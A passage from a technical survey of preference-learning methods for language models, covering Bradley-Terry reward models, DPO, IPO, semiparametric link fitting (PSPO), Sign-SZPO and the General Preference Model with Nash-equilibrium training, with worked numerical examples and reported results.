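The judge makes fewer mistakes when the difference in reward is larger, which probably explains why pairing answers from different prompts helps. Sun and colleagues calculate the effect for Gaussian rewards. If rewards within a prompt have a standard deviation of 1 and β is 1, the judge labels 67.5% of same-prompt pairs correctly. If the average reward also varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 1, pairing answers from different prompts raises this to 72.5%.

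Two further tests support the explanation. The researchers scored ten answers to each prompt and built same-prompt pairs from either the two middle-scoring answers or the best and the worst. Training on the middle pairs often produced nearly useless reward models, and cross-prompt comparisons helped greatly. With the extreme pairs, cross-prompt comparisons brought little benefit but did no obvious harm. Random same-prompt pairs had reward differences about as small as those of the middle pairs, so the problem is probably common in real datasets.

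Cross-prompt comparisons could also give different prompts a shared zero point. However, the simulated judge scores every answer on one scale, so comparing a joke with tax advice is no harder for it than comparing two jokes. People may not have a clear preference between a joke and tax advice, and Sun and colleagues did not test human judges.

### Where order is enough

Best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the scores, so a reward model that ranks every pair correctly is always optimal for it, as Razin and colleagues prove.

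The order has to be right for the answers that the policy produces. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, a reward model trained on answers from a public dataset ranked 76% of that dataset's pairs correctly, but only 59% of pairs from the policy they were training. A reward model trained on the policy's own answers ranked 63% of the dataset's pairs and 66% of the policy's pairs correctly. The second model would be the better choice for picking among this policy's answers, even though it does worse on a fixed benchmark.

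### The gamble

Sun and colleagues make the broader claim that applying an increasing function to the reward "won't affect optimization results". That is not true when the aim is to maximise expected reward.

Suppose outcomes can be worth 0, 1 or 3. An even gamble between 0 and 3 is worth 1.5 on average, which is more than a sure 1. Taking square roots changes the values to 0, 1 and 1.73 without changing their order, but the gamble is now worth 0.87 on average, less than the sure 1. A learned reward can therefore rank every outcome correctly and still lead to the wrong choice when outcomes are uncertain.

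This choice would not arise for a policy that could produce the outcome worth 3 every time. But a language model answers all prompts with the same parameters, so training may improve some answers and make others worse. One version of the model might get a reward of 0 on one prompt and 3 on another, while a second version gets 1 on both. The first version has the higher average true reward, but the second has the higher average if we take the square root of each reward.

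Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove an impossibility result for this problem. If the data record only which answer is better on each prompt, no algorithm can always find the best model among those that training could produce. In their example, one model corrects a dangerous medical error and another improves the style of two harmless answers. The second model wins on two prompts out of three, but the first is far more valuable. They also found such trade-offs in practice. After a run of DPO training, the loss had risen on 27% of validation prompts, although the overall loss had fallen.

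Bradley-Terry seems to avoid the problem because it infers the size of the gap in reward between two answers from how often judges prefer one to the other. Whitfill and Slocum object that this frequency does not measure importance. Nearly everyone would prefer an answer with an obvious spelling mistake removed, or with dangerous medical advice removed, so both improvements get a similar gap. When each pair is judged only once, the network also has to infer the frequency from similar pairs.

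Their alternative is to ask annotators how much they would pay for the better answer. Five annotators did this for more than 25,000 pairs, which took them roughly 6% to 10% longer than choosing. A model trained on the amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on the choices. This is weak evidence against Bradley-Terry, because only the first model was trained on amounts. The annotators also never had to spend their own money.

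### With a penalty for leaving the reference policy

The penalty in reinforcement learning keeps a policy from putting all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, so the sizes of the rewards affect even a fully trained policy. The best policy under this penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by a number proportional to e^(r/λ), where r is the answer's reward. *EXACT* (2026) derives this rule from the condition for the highest penalised objective:

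r − λ(log(π/π_ref) + 1) + μ = 0

where π is the answer's new probability, π_ref is its original probability, and the constant μ makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the reference policy produces three answers equally often, with true rewards of 0, 1 and 3. The table shows the best policy for the true reward and for its square root.

| Reward used in training | λ | Answer worth 0 | Answer worth 1 | Answer worth 3 | Average true reward |
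|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.33 |
| True reward | 1 | 4% | 11% | 84% | 2.65 |
| Square root | 1 | 11% | 29% | 60% | 2.10 |
| Square root | 0.448 | 2% | 16% | 82% | 2.63 |

With the same λ, taking square roots lowers the average true reward considerably. Most of the loss comes from the smaller scale of the rewards, which makes the penalty relatively stronger. In the last row, λ is low enough for the policy to move as far from the reference policy as it does with the true reward, and the policy loses less than 1% of the average reward.

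Adjusting λ can't correct a distortion that differs between prompts. Suppose two answers to one prompt are worth 0 and 1, and two answers to another are worth 8 and 9. With the true reward and λ = 1, training multiplies the odds of the better answer by 2.7 on both prompts. If the reward is replaced by its square root, training multiplies them by 2.7 on the first prompt and 1.2 on the second, and no λ makes these factors equal. Some developers deliberately accept this kind of distortion when they squash a reward before reinforcement learning, because the highest scores are unreliable.

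The distortion can also slow training, as it did with Razin and colleagues' reward, which was compressed but ranked responses perfectly. Correct ranking still helps in reinforcement learning. In the same experiments, policies trained with more accurate reward models typically reached a given true reward while moving less from the starting policy.

### Training on ranks alone

The sizes of learned scores may be so unreliable that a developer does better to use only their order. *GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tests this by modifying GRPO, which standardises the rewards within each group of answers to a prompt. GOPO replaces those rewards with evenly spaced numbers, from 2 for the best answer to −2 for the worst.

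For a group with rewards of 0, 1 and 3, the two algorithms give the answers these weights:

| Method | Answer worth 0 | Answer worth 1 | Answer worth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, true reward | −1.07 | −0.27 | 1.34 |
| GRPO, square root | −1.28 | 0.13 | 1.16 |
| GOPO, either reward | −2 | 0 | 2 |

Training makes an answer more likely if its weight is positive and less likely if its weight is negative. GRPO therefore makes the middle answer less likely under the true reward and more likely under the square root. GOPO treats both rewards identically, so it avoids this kind of distortion, but it also can't use the fact that 3 is much better than 1.

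Choi and colleagues trained three sizes of the language model Qwen3 and asked GPT-5 to compare the outputs of GOPO and GRPO at the same training step. With the largest model, which has 8 billion parameters, GOPO won 52% to 61% of comparisons on summaries and 46% to 59% on chat answers. Its advantage was similar but mostly narrower with the smaller models. On summaries and chat, GOPO also reached GRPO's highest validation reward in about half as many steps.

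Part of this advantage may come from larger updates. With eight answers per prompt, as in these experiments, GOPO's weights have a mean square of 1.71, compared with 1 for GRPO. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the larger weights move the policy away from the reference policy faster. Both algorithms used the same learning rate, so comparing them at equal training steps favours the one that moves faster if neither has finished improving. A fairer test of ranks against magnitudes would give both sets of weights the same mean square and compare policies at equal distances from the reference policy.

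## DPO, IPO and PSPO: rewards read off a policy, with a fixed or fitted link

*Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO; Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) computes the reward from the language model itself, by comparing the probability the model gives an answer with the probability the reference policy gives the same answer. It therefore doesn't use the small scoring layer found at the end of most reward models for chat assistants.

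### From the best policy back to its reward

The derivation starts from the best policy under a penalty of strength λ for leaving the reference policy. For a given prompt, this policy gives an answer y the probability

π(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/λ) / Z, with Z = Σ π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/λ), summed over all possible answers

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can calculate Z exactly for a language model, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 answers of 100 tokens. Reinforcement learning avoids the calculation by moving towards the best policy through trial and error.

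Rafailov and colleagues solve the equation for the reward instead. Taking logarithms gives

r(y) = λ log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + λ log Z

A policy that is optimal for some reward therefore reveals that reward, up to a constant shared by all answers to the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the gap between two rewards, so the constant cancels:

r(A) − r(B) = λ log(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − λ log(π(B)/π_ref(B))

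DPO puts this gap into the logistic loss and trains the language model on it directly:

L = −log σ(λ log(π(preferred)/π_ref(preferred)) − λ log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)))

Fitting the reward and finding the best policy for it become a single step. The earlier example shows the result for λ = 1. Its three answers have rewards of 0, 1 and 3, and the reference policy produces them equally often.

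| True reward | Reference policy | Best policy | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 4% | −2.07 |
| 1 | 33% | 11% | −1.07 |
| 3 | 33% | 84% | 0.93 |

Every log-ratio is 2.07 below the true reward. That difference is log Z, and the gaps of 1 and 2 are intact.

The constant cancels only because the preference model uses only the difference between two rewards. If annotators rated single answers, as in HelpSteer2-Preference, a regression loss would compare r(y) with the rating, and Z would remain in the formula. Z would also remain if judges compared answers to two different prompts, because each prompt has its own Z. The cross-prompt comparisons that helped in Sun and colleagues' experiments therefore don't fit into DPO. The constant would still cancel if a probit link replaced the logistic one.

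Rafailov and colleagues prove that any reward function the Bradley-Terry model can express has an equivalent log-ratio, which predicts the same preferences and leads to the same best policy. The log-ratio also sets a zero point for each prompt, since an answer scores zero when training has left its probability unchanged. The scores are more constrained than those of a linear output because probabilities add up to 1. Raising one answer's score therefore means lowering others, and the average score of the reference policy's own answers can never be above zero.

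The first test of DPO was writing positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier supplying the true reward. DPO earned more reward than PPO at every distance from the reference policy, even when PPO trained on the true reward. PPO with the true reward has the best possible policy as its target, so this result shows that PPO was optimising poorly rather than that a log-ratio is a better reward. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. People preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. The largest model tested had 6 billion parameters.

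Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025) note that DPO and similar methods learn only from answers already in the preference dataset, whereas reinforcement learning scores new answers as the policy changes.

### When every label agrees

In the DPO loss, λ only multiplies the log-ratios. As with any logistic loss, unanimous labels push the gap between two scores towards infinity, so if every judge prefers A to B, training pushes the probability of B towards zero whatever the value of λ. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, object that the penalty meant to keep the policy close to the reference policy then has no effect.

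Small samples make unanimous labels common. If 80% of people prefer A, three judges will all choose A 51% of the time. Most preference datasets for language models have only one label per pair, so the labels for each pair are always unanimous.

Weight penalties and early stopping keep a separate reward model's scores finite, so the penalty in the later reinforcement learning stage can still limit how far the policy moves from the reference policy. DPO has no second stage, so it relies mainly on early stopping to limit this movement.

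Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose identity preference optimisation (IPO), which replaces the reward with the probability that an answer beats a random answer from the policy that generated the data. This is a win rate between 0 and 1, much like the centred sigmoid of Fu and colleagues, but IPO needs neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning. Let h be the gap between the preferred and rejected answers' log-ratios, without the factor λ. The loss is

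(h − 1/(2λ))²

The target comes from counting each comparison in both orders. A win has a target of 1/λ and a loss has a target of 0, so h is fitted to 1/λ in one order and −h is fitted to 0 in the other. The total squared error is smallest at h = 1/(2λ). With λ = 0.1, h is 5, which multiplies the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one by e^5, or about 148.

If judges disagree, the best gap for a single pair shrinks in proportion to the majority. The table compares it with DPO's.

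| Judges who prefer A | DPO, λ = 0.1 | IPO, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 3.0 |
| 95% | 29.4 | 4.5 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 4.9 |
| 100% | no limit | 5.0 |

λ has different units in the two methods, so the columns differ in scale as well as shape. The important difference is in the last rows. Going from 95% to 99% agreement adds 16.6 to DPO's gap and 0.4 to IPO's. For one pair, IPO amounts to using a straight line as the link, P(A preferred) = ½ + λh, and fitting it by least squares.

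The researchers tested both methods on three possible answers, a, b and c, with one comparison for each pair. Answer a beat the other two, and b beat c. After training, DPO always produced a, for every λ they tried. With a reference policy that produces the three equally often, the IPO loss is lowest when the probability of a is 96% for λ = 0.1 and 45% for λ = 1, so λ again controls how far the policy moves. All their experiments were toy problems of this size, with no language model, so they show the mechanism but not how much it matters in practice.

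IPO's finite target has drawbacks. When each pair has one label, a trivial improvement and a vital one get the same target. IPO also uses a squared loss, so its gradient is unbounded. If a pair already has the right gap of 5, one wrong label produces a gradient twice as large as a label on a new pair does. Under the logistic link, the gradient levels off.

The target is also relative to the reference policy. Suppose λ is 0.1 and the reference policy is 200 times as likely to produce the rejected answer as the preferred one. A policy with zero loss multiplies the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one by only 148, so it still produces the rejected answer more often. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves the general form of this condition. Differences of this size are easy to find, since the probability of an answer shrinks with every token.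 The log-ratio, and therefore the implicit reward, still ranks such a pair correctly even though the policy favours the rejected answer.

### Extending the log-ratio to many steps

DPO treats a whole answer as one decision. A robot's clip contains many, and applying the same derivation to partial returns leaves something behind. Every state has its own version of λ log Z, which is the value of that state under the penalised objective. If outcomes are certain and there is no discounting, adding up the rewards in a clip gives

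partial return = λ × (sum of the log-ratios) + value of the first state − value of the last state

Two clips usually start and end in different states, so these values don't cancel when a judge compares them.

*Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) solves this by using regret, the measure of decision quality that Knox and colleagues proposed. Regret already accounts for the values of the first and last states, so only the log-ratios remain. In the method's basic form, which has no reference policy, a clip's score is

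Σ γ^t × λ log π(action at step t), summed over the clip

where γ is the discount factor. The version with a reference policy, which *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) restates, uses log(π/π_ref) in place of log π. With one-step clips that start from the same state, it is the same as DPO.

Suppose the policy assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 to the two actions in clip A, and 0.5 and 0.2 to those in clip B. With λ = 1 and no discounting, the strengths of the two clips in the original Bradley-Terry formula are 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. The predicted probability that a judge prefers A is 0.72/0.82, or 88%. Training raises the probabilities of the actions in preferred clips relative to those in rejected ones, without estimating a value function, which is the hardest computation in Knox and colleagues' method.

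The method still assumes that judges recognise good decisions. It also learns how good each action is in one environment without separating out the reward, so a developer who changes the environment can't simply reuse the result.

### How well a log-ratio scores new answers

Any model trained with DPO can also serve as a reward model, because its log-ratios score any answer. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared these implicit rewards with rewards from the usual linear layer. Both types of reward model were trained from the same six language models, of 1 to 8 billion parameters, with the same data and Bradley-Terry loss. The table shows how often each type ranked test pairs correctly.

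| Training data | Test pairs | Linear layer | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same source | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Reworded or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | Same source | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | Maths from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The log-ratio did worse when test answers reworded familiar content. In a simpler experiment, the researchers wrote four replies that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, trained models to prefer agreement, and then tested them on paraphrases of the replies. The linear layer ranked all the paraphrases correctly, while the log-ratio was right about 2% of the time, far below chance.

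They explain this by tracing how one training update changes another answer's score. With a linear layer, the score rises if the answer's internal state resembles the preferred answer's more than the rejected one's. Answers with similar meanings tend to have similar internal states, so their scores tend to rise together. A log-ratio score instead depends on the particular tokens. If training makes "Yes" more likely as the first word, alternatives such as "Agreed" become less likely. An answer with the same meaning can then score lower because it starts with a different word.

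Razin and colleagues prove that the log-ratio's accuracy on unseen tokens stays at exactly 50% in a simplified case with one-token answers and frozen internal states. The linear layer can do better if the internal states are well organised. In their experiments, they trained whole networks on full answers, so the results support the explanation beyond the simplified case.

Another explanation was that an implicit reward model has a harder task because it must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. These are easy to check but hard to find. The log-ratio identified valid routes 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the linear layer, even though the same language model never generated a valid route. This is possible because a log-ratio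 measures change relative to the reference policy, so an answer can score highly even if its probability has only risen from 10^(−30) to 10^(−28).

The advantage of almost 10 percentage points on maths and code after chat training is still unexplained, and it means that the linear layer is not always the better choice. But a developer who wants to rank new answers to familiar kinds of prompts would do better to train a linear layer than to reuse a DPO model's log-ratios. These results cover only ranking accuracy, so they don't show that a policy trained with DPO writes worse answers than one trained with reinforcement learning.

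### Many policies with the same loss

The derivation of DPO assumes that only one policy best fits the comparisons. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model*, object that the Bradley-Terry model does not always have a unique best fit. The DPO loss can then have several minima, only one of which matches the true reward up to a constant.

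Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give an example of the same problem for IPO. A prompt has three possible answers, but the dataset compares only the first two. Suppose the best fit gives those two odds of four to one. A policy that produces the three answers 80%, 20% and 0% of the time has these odds, and so does one that produces them 8%, 2% and 90% of the time, so both have the same loss. Real datasets always have this problem, because each prompt has two labelled answers and an astronomical number of unlabelled ones. The probabilities of the unlabelled answers depend on where training starts and how the network generalises.

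Hong and colleagues propose an energy-based model, which they also call the Infinite Preference Model, that always has a unique best fit. Policies trained with it consistently beat DPO on open benchmarks. But real training data are finite, so the improvement could come from the new loss function rather than from uniqueness.

### If the link is wrong

DPO and contrastive preference learning both use the logistic link to infer reward gaps from choices. A wrong link may do little harm when a developer only wants the best of several answers, because the rewards only need to rank the answers correctly, which Sun and colleagues call order consistency. A DPO policy is more sensitive to a wrong link because the sizes of the gaps determine its probabilities.

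Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, studies this problem with a family of links that has an adjustable shift s:

P(A preferred) = ½ σ(4(d − s)) + ½ σ(4(d + s))

Here d is the true reward gap. The formula describes judges who each favour one answer by s, half of them the first answer and half the second. At s = 0 the link is logistic. At s = 1.5, judges barely react to small gaps but become decisive quite suddenly as the gap grows.

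| True gap | Judges who prefer A, s = 1.5 | Gap that a logistic link infers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51% | 0.04 |
| 1 | 56% | 0.24 |
| 1.5 | 75% | 1.10 |
| 2 | 94% | 2.76 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 6.69 |

The order stays the same, but doubling the true gap from 1 to 2 makes the inferred gap more than eleven times as large, which no single change of scale can correct.

The inferred gaps are also inconsistent with each other. Suppose A is better than B by 1, and B is better than C by 1. A logistic model that fits both pairs gives A an advantage of 0.48 over C and predicts that 62% of judges will prefer A, but 94% do. Such inconsistencies can be used to infer the shape of the link if the data contain at least three answers to compare. If a prompt had only two possible answers, many combinations of link and gap would explain the choices equally well.

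### Fitting the policy and the link together

Kallus's first method, profiled semiparametric preference optimisation (PSPO), keeps DPO's log-ratio and drops the logistic formula. If the best policy is among those the network can represent, then

P(A preferred) = Ψ(t), with t = log(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − log(π(B)/π_ref(B))

where Ψ is an unknown function that never decreases. Econometricians call this a single-index model, because the prompt and both answers affect the choice only through one number, the index t. The prompt's constant cancels, as in DPO. The penalty strength λ disappears into Ψ, since stretching the index and compressing the link changes no prediction.

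To evaluate a policy, PSPO calculates t for every comparison and sorts the comparisons by t, lowest first. It then fits the link by finding the non-decreasing function of t that makes the observed choices most likely. Suppose the sorted choices are B, B, A, B, A, A. The fitted probability of choosing A can't fall as t rises, so the third and fourth comparisons share the value ½, giving 0, 0, ½, ½, 1, 1. Those two comparisons each add log 2 to the loss, for a total of 1.39. A policy that sorted the choices as B, B, B, A, A, A would have zero loss. Statisticians call the resulting likelihood profiled, because PSPO refits the link for each policy to maximize it.

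PSPO alternates between fitting the link and adjusting the policy for a few steps with the link held fixed. The likelihood depends only on how the log-ratios order the comparisons, so multiplying every log-ratio by 10 doesn't change it. The developer therefore decides separately how far the policy may move from the reference policy, and rescales the log-ratios to match that limit. This also addresses the objection that motivated IPO, because even unanimous labels can't move the final policy past the limit.

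Kallus proves that the rescaled policy approaches the best policy within the budget as the number of comparisons grows. The theorem gives no rate, so it doesn't say how many comparisons are enough. It also depends on several assumptions:

- The network can represent the best policy.
- The dataset covers the answers that the reference policy would produce.
- The set of possible policies isn't so flexible that it could sort any labels perfectly.
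- One link applies to every prompt and every pair.

The last assumption is probably the hardest to satisfy. If judges are more careful with cooking questions than with legal ones, the same gap leads to different choice probabilities, and no single Ψ fits both. Kallus considers a weaker model in which the link can differ between pairs as long as the better answer wins more than half the time. But that model generally doesn't determine the sizes of the gaps unless the index is a weighted sum of features.

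Two related methods do have guaranteed convergence rates. Orthogonalised SPO (OSPO) uses smoothing to estimate the share of judges who choose A near each value of t, and is designed to keep small errors in this estimate from affecting the policy much. Ranking SPO (RSPO) looks at pairs of comparisons, and rewards a policy for giving a higher t to comparisons that A won than to those that B won. For one moderately complex class of policies, halving the guaranteed error bound takes about 16 times as many comparisons with OSPO and about 4,000 times as many with RSPO.

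### What a flexible link achieved

Kallus first tested the methods on a simulated task with ten possible answers, 1,000 comparisons and 1,000 repetitions. All of them performed well with a logistic link. As the shift s rose to 1.5, DPO's reward fell, and so did RSPO's, because its practical version still uses a logistic loss. PSPO's reward stayed roughly level, and OSPO's was the highest at every shift.

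The second test used Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, with two answers to each of 5,000 prompts. A larger reward model supplied the true scores, and Kallus simulated choices from these scores with the same family of links. DPO again performed worse as the link moved away from the logistic shape, while the new methods declined less. This time RSPO was the steadiest, and PSPO and OSPO were erratic. Kallus ran only four repetitions and advises reading the results qualitatively.

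PSPO is unstable because its fitted link is a step function. Where the link is flat, a small change in t doesn't change its output, so the policy gets no gradient. For the language model, Kallus had to smooth the steps and mix in 5% of a logistic link. PSPO therefore lacks the smooth, predictable loss that makes DPO easy to train, and its practical version still relies partly on the logistic assumption.

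Both tests show that a badly wrong link can hurt DPO. They don't show that people's choices follow such a link, because all the judges were programs with an artificial link. A smaller error, such as the difference between the logistic and probit links, would hardly justify the extra complexity.

### Using only the direction of preference

*Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) does not fit a link. Its algorithm makes a small random change to all the policy's parameters, runs the old and new versions, and asks judges which behaves better. It then moves the parameters in the direction of the change if most votes go to the new version, and in the opposite direction otherwise, regardless of the size of the majority.

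The link only has to increase smoothly, treat both options alike and have a positive slope at zero. Zhang and Ying prove that the algorithm approaches a point where no small change to the policy would improve its average return. That may be a local optimum instead of the best policy. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the remaining slope is at most

√d × (√(H/T) + 1/(√σ′(0) × N^(1/4)) + √ε)

where d is the number of parameters, H the length of an episode, T the number of updates and N the number of votes per update. The term σ′(0) is the link's slope at zero, which is higher for more discerning judges, and ε reflects the smallest difference in average return that judges can reliably detect.

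Because N enters as a fourth root, halving the second term requires 16 times as many votes. The factor √d is about 30,000 for a model with a billion parameters, so the bound guarantees little for language models. The paper's own experiments support the claim that the algorithm tolerates a wrong link.

A majority vote can also favour the wrong policy when outcomes vary. Suppose the old policy always earns 1, and the new one earns 3 in 40% of episodes and 0 in the rest. The new policy averages 1.2, but a judge who compares single episodes correctly will prefer the old one 60% of the time. Zhang and Ying therefore ask judges to compare batches by their average return. In this example, an error-free judge would prefer the new policy 62% of the time with ten episodes per batch, and about 91% with 100.

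Sign-SZPO assumes less about the shape of judges' errors than DPO does, but the judges' work is much harder, since few people could watch 100 episodes and average them in their heads. It also needs new votes for every update, while DPO, IPO and PSPO can learn from one fixed dataset.

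## The General Preference Model: preferences that no single score can express

PSPO fits its link to the data, but like Bradley-Terry it still works from the gap between two numbers. Models of this kind can't represent preferences that run in a circle. Suppose judges prefer A to B 70% of the time, B to C 70% of the time, and C to A 70% of the time. Under the logistic link, each preference needs a score gap of 0.85. But the gaps around a loop always add up to zero:

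[s(A) − s(B)] + [s(B) − s(C)] + [s(C) − s(A)] = 0

If judges compare the three pairs equally often, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. Its average loss is 0.69, the same as guessing. A model that gave the preferred answer in each pair a 70% chance would have a loss of 0.61, the lowest possible with judges this inconsistent. More data or a larger network would not close this gap for the Bradley-Terry model.

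Preferences like these are called intransitive. Giving each answer a single score leaves little freedom to represent them, because nine answers form 36 pairs but their scores have only eight independent differences.

### A vector for each answer

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, replace the score with a short vector, a list of two to eight numbers in their main experiments. Their General Preference Model (GPM) keeps the logistic link but changes what goes into it. In two dimensions, if A has the vector (a₁, a₂) and B has (b₁, b₂), then

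P(A preferred) = σ(a₁b₂ − a₂b₁)

Swapping A and B reverses the sign of the product, a property called skew symmetry, so the two probabilities add up to 1. If the second number in every vector is 1, the product becomes a₁ − b₁ and the model reduces to Bradley-Terry.

For vectors of length 1, the product is the sine of the angle from A to B. Three vectors 120 degrees apart therefore solve the cycle:

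| Answer | Direction | Vector |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0° | (1, 0) |
| B | 120° | (−0.5, 0.87) |
| C | 240° | (−0.5, −0.87) |

The product is 0.87 for A against B, B against C and C against A, so the model predicts a 70.4% chance that the first option in each pair is preferred. Shortening the vectors by about 1% lowers this to 70%.

With more dimensions, the model splits each vector into pairs of numbers, computes the product for each pair and adds the results. The weight of each pair depends on the prompt, so one quality could matter more for a medical question and another for a poem. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with enough dimensions, the model can reproduce any table of preferences. For an even number of answers, it needs no more dimensions than there are answers.

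### Reading both answers at once

A more obvious way to represent cycles is to use a network that reads the prompt and both answers together and outputs a probability. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) points out that such a network reduces to Bradley-Terry only if its output is a difference between two separate scores.

The drawback of a joint network is that it has to run once for every pair. Comparing every pair among 500 answers takes 124,750 runs, while GPM needs 500, as Bradley-Terry does, followed by fast arithmetic on the vectors. The order of the two answers also affects a joint network's prediction. Shuffling the order during training reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, and running every pair both ways doubles the number of runs.

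A joint network can, however, compare the two texts directly. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) trained both kinds of model, each with 3 billion parameters, on about 93,000 comparisons of summaries. The joint network matched people's choices on about 78% of test pairs, compared with 76% for the single-score model. This small advantage could come entirely from comparing the summaries directly, so it isn't evidence of cycles.

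### What GPM's reward-model tests show

Zhang and colleagues trained GPM and Bradley-Terry models on the same 80,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench. With the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, GPM averaged 82.3 and Bradley-Terry 74.9. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, GPM averaged 91.9 and Bradley-Terry 90.6. The GPM scores are the best from several vector lengths, and three of the sixteen GPM versions built on Llama did slightly worse than Bradley-Terry.

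RewardBench pairs one preferred answer with one rejected answer, so a single score could in principle rank every pair correctly. GPM's gains there must come from something other than its ability to represent cycles. The extra numbers may make the network easier to train, which would fit the larger gain on the smaller model.

In a second test, Zhang and colleagues built cycles of preferences from the UltraFeedback dataset, which has ratings of each answer for honesty, truthfulness, helpfulness and instruction-following. They changed the criterion from pair to pair, so that A might beat B on honesty, B beat C on helpfulness, and C beat A on honesty. On four datasets of 216 to 363 examples, GPM predicted 100% of the preferences correctly, while Bradley-Terry predicted 50% to 63%.

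The researchers describe Bradley-Terry's performance as random guessing, but three of its four results were above 61%. The ceiling is 67%, because no single score can get more than two of the three preferences in a cycle right. The test confirms that GPM can learn cycles, as the mathematics implies. The researchers created these cycles by switching criteria, so the test doesn't show that judges produce them.

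### What to maximise when there is no reward

With a cycle, there is no best answer for reinforcement learning to aim at. Munos and colleagues instead look for a policy that no other policy can beat:

π\* = the policy π that maximises min P(π beats π′), with the minimum over all policies π′

P(π beats π′) is the probability that a judge prefers an answer from policy π to an answer from policy π′. This probability defines a game in which two players each choose a policy. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also uses the term "von Neumann winner" for this solution.

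In the 70% cycle, a policy that always answers A wins only 30% of the time against one that always answers C. A policy that picks each of the three answers with equal probability wins 50% of the time against any opponent. No policy can guarantee more than that, because any policy wins 50% of the time against a copy of itself.

If one answer beats every other head to head, the equilibrium is to give that answer every time. When Bradley-Terry holds, this is also the answer with the highest reward. But when the policy is restricted, maximizing average reward and finding the equilibrium can lead to different policies, even without a cycle. Munos and colleagues give an example with three answers whose rewards are 0, 0.69 and 2.20. A policy that gives the worst answer two thirds of the time and the best answer one third has an average reward of 0.73, compared with 0.69 for the middle answer. Yet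 judges prefer the middle answer to that policy's answers 50.5% of the time.

Cycles also make a reward model depend on which answers are in its training data. Munos and colleagues prove that the best Bradley-Terry fit matches each answer's average win rate against the answers in the data. If the current policy produces A 60% of the time, and B and C 20% each, the fitted scores in the 70% cycle are 0.33 for C, 0 for A and −0.33 for B. Reinforcement learning then moves the policy towards C, the next round of data contains mostly C, and the new reward model scores B highest, even though the judges' preferences have not changed.

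### Training towards the equilibrium

Munos and colleagues train a policy this way by drawing one answer from the current policy and one from an opponent, then rewarding the policy with the predicted probability that its answer wins. They also penalise both players for diverging from the reference policy. The penalty gives the game a single equilibrium, which *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies as the quantal response equilibrium from economics.

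The choice of opponent matters. A policy that trains against itself can go round in circles, from A to C to B and back to A. In the researchers' algorithm, Nash-MD, the opponent is a blend of the current policy and the reference policy. For policies with a separate adjustable probability for each answer, they prove that after T steps the divergence from the equilibrium is at most

8 / (τ²(T + 1))

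where τ is the strength of the penalty. With τ = 0.1, bringing this bound down to 0.1 takes about 8,000 steps.

Munos and colleagues trained policies against several opponents on a summarising task and compared them using Google's PaLM 2 as the judge. The best policy trained against a mixture of mostly its current self and a little of the reference policy. It beat a self-play policy 59% of the time, a policy trained only against the reference policy 84% of the time, and a policy trained on an ordinary reward model 60% of the time. The researchers caution against reading the last result as a win for the Nash approach, since the two policies learned from different models of the judges.

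The policy that minimises the IPO loss is also the Nash equilibrium of the penalised game if the answers come from the current policy instead of a fixed dataset. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*.

Zhang and colleagues use a different target, called General Preference Optimization (GPO). It raises an answer's probability according to its average log-odds of beating the current policy's other answers. Under Bradley-Terry, these average log-odds equal the answer's reward minus a constant, so GPO amounts to ordinary reward maximisation. To compare GPO with SPPO, an existing method that uses win rates, they trained an 8-billion-parameter chatbot for three rounds with each method. GPT-4 Turbo judged the chatbot's answers against GPT-4 Turbo's own, with and without a correction for answer length.

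| Method and size of reward model | Win rate, Bradley-Terry | Win rate, GPM | Length-corrected, Bradley-Terry | Length-corrected, GPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO, 2 billion | 42.1% | 45.6% | 40.0% | 36.1% |
| SPPO, 8 billion | 40.9% | 41.6% | 42.6% | 39.5% |
| GPO, 2 billion | 44.2% | 48.3% | 42.2% | 37.7% |
| GPO, 8 billion | 38.6% | 41.5% | 40.4% | 39.0% |

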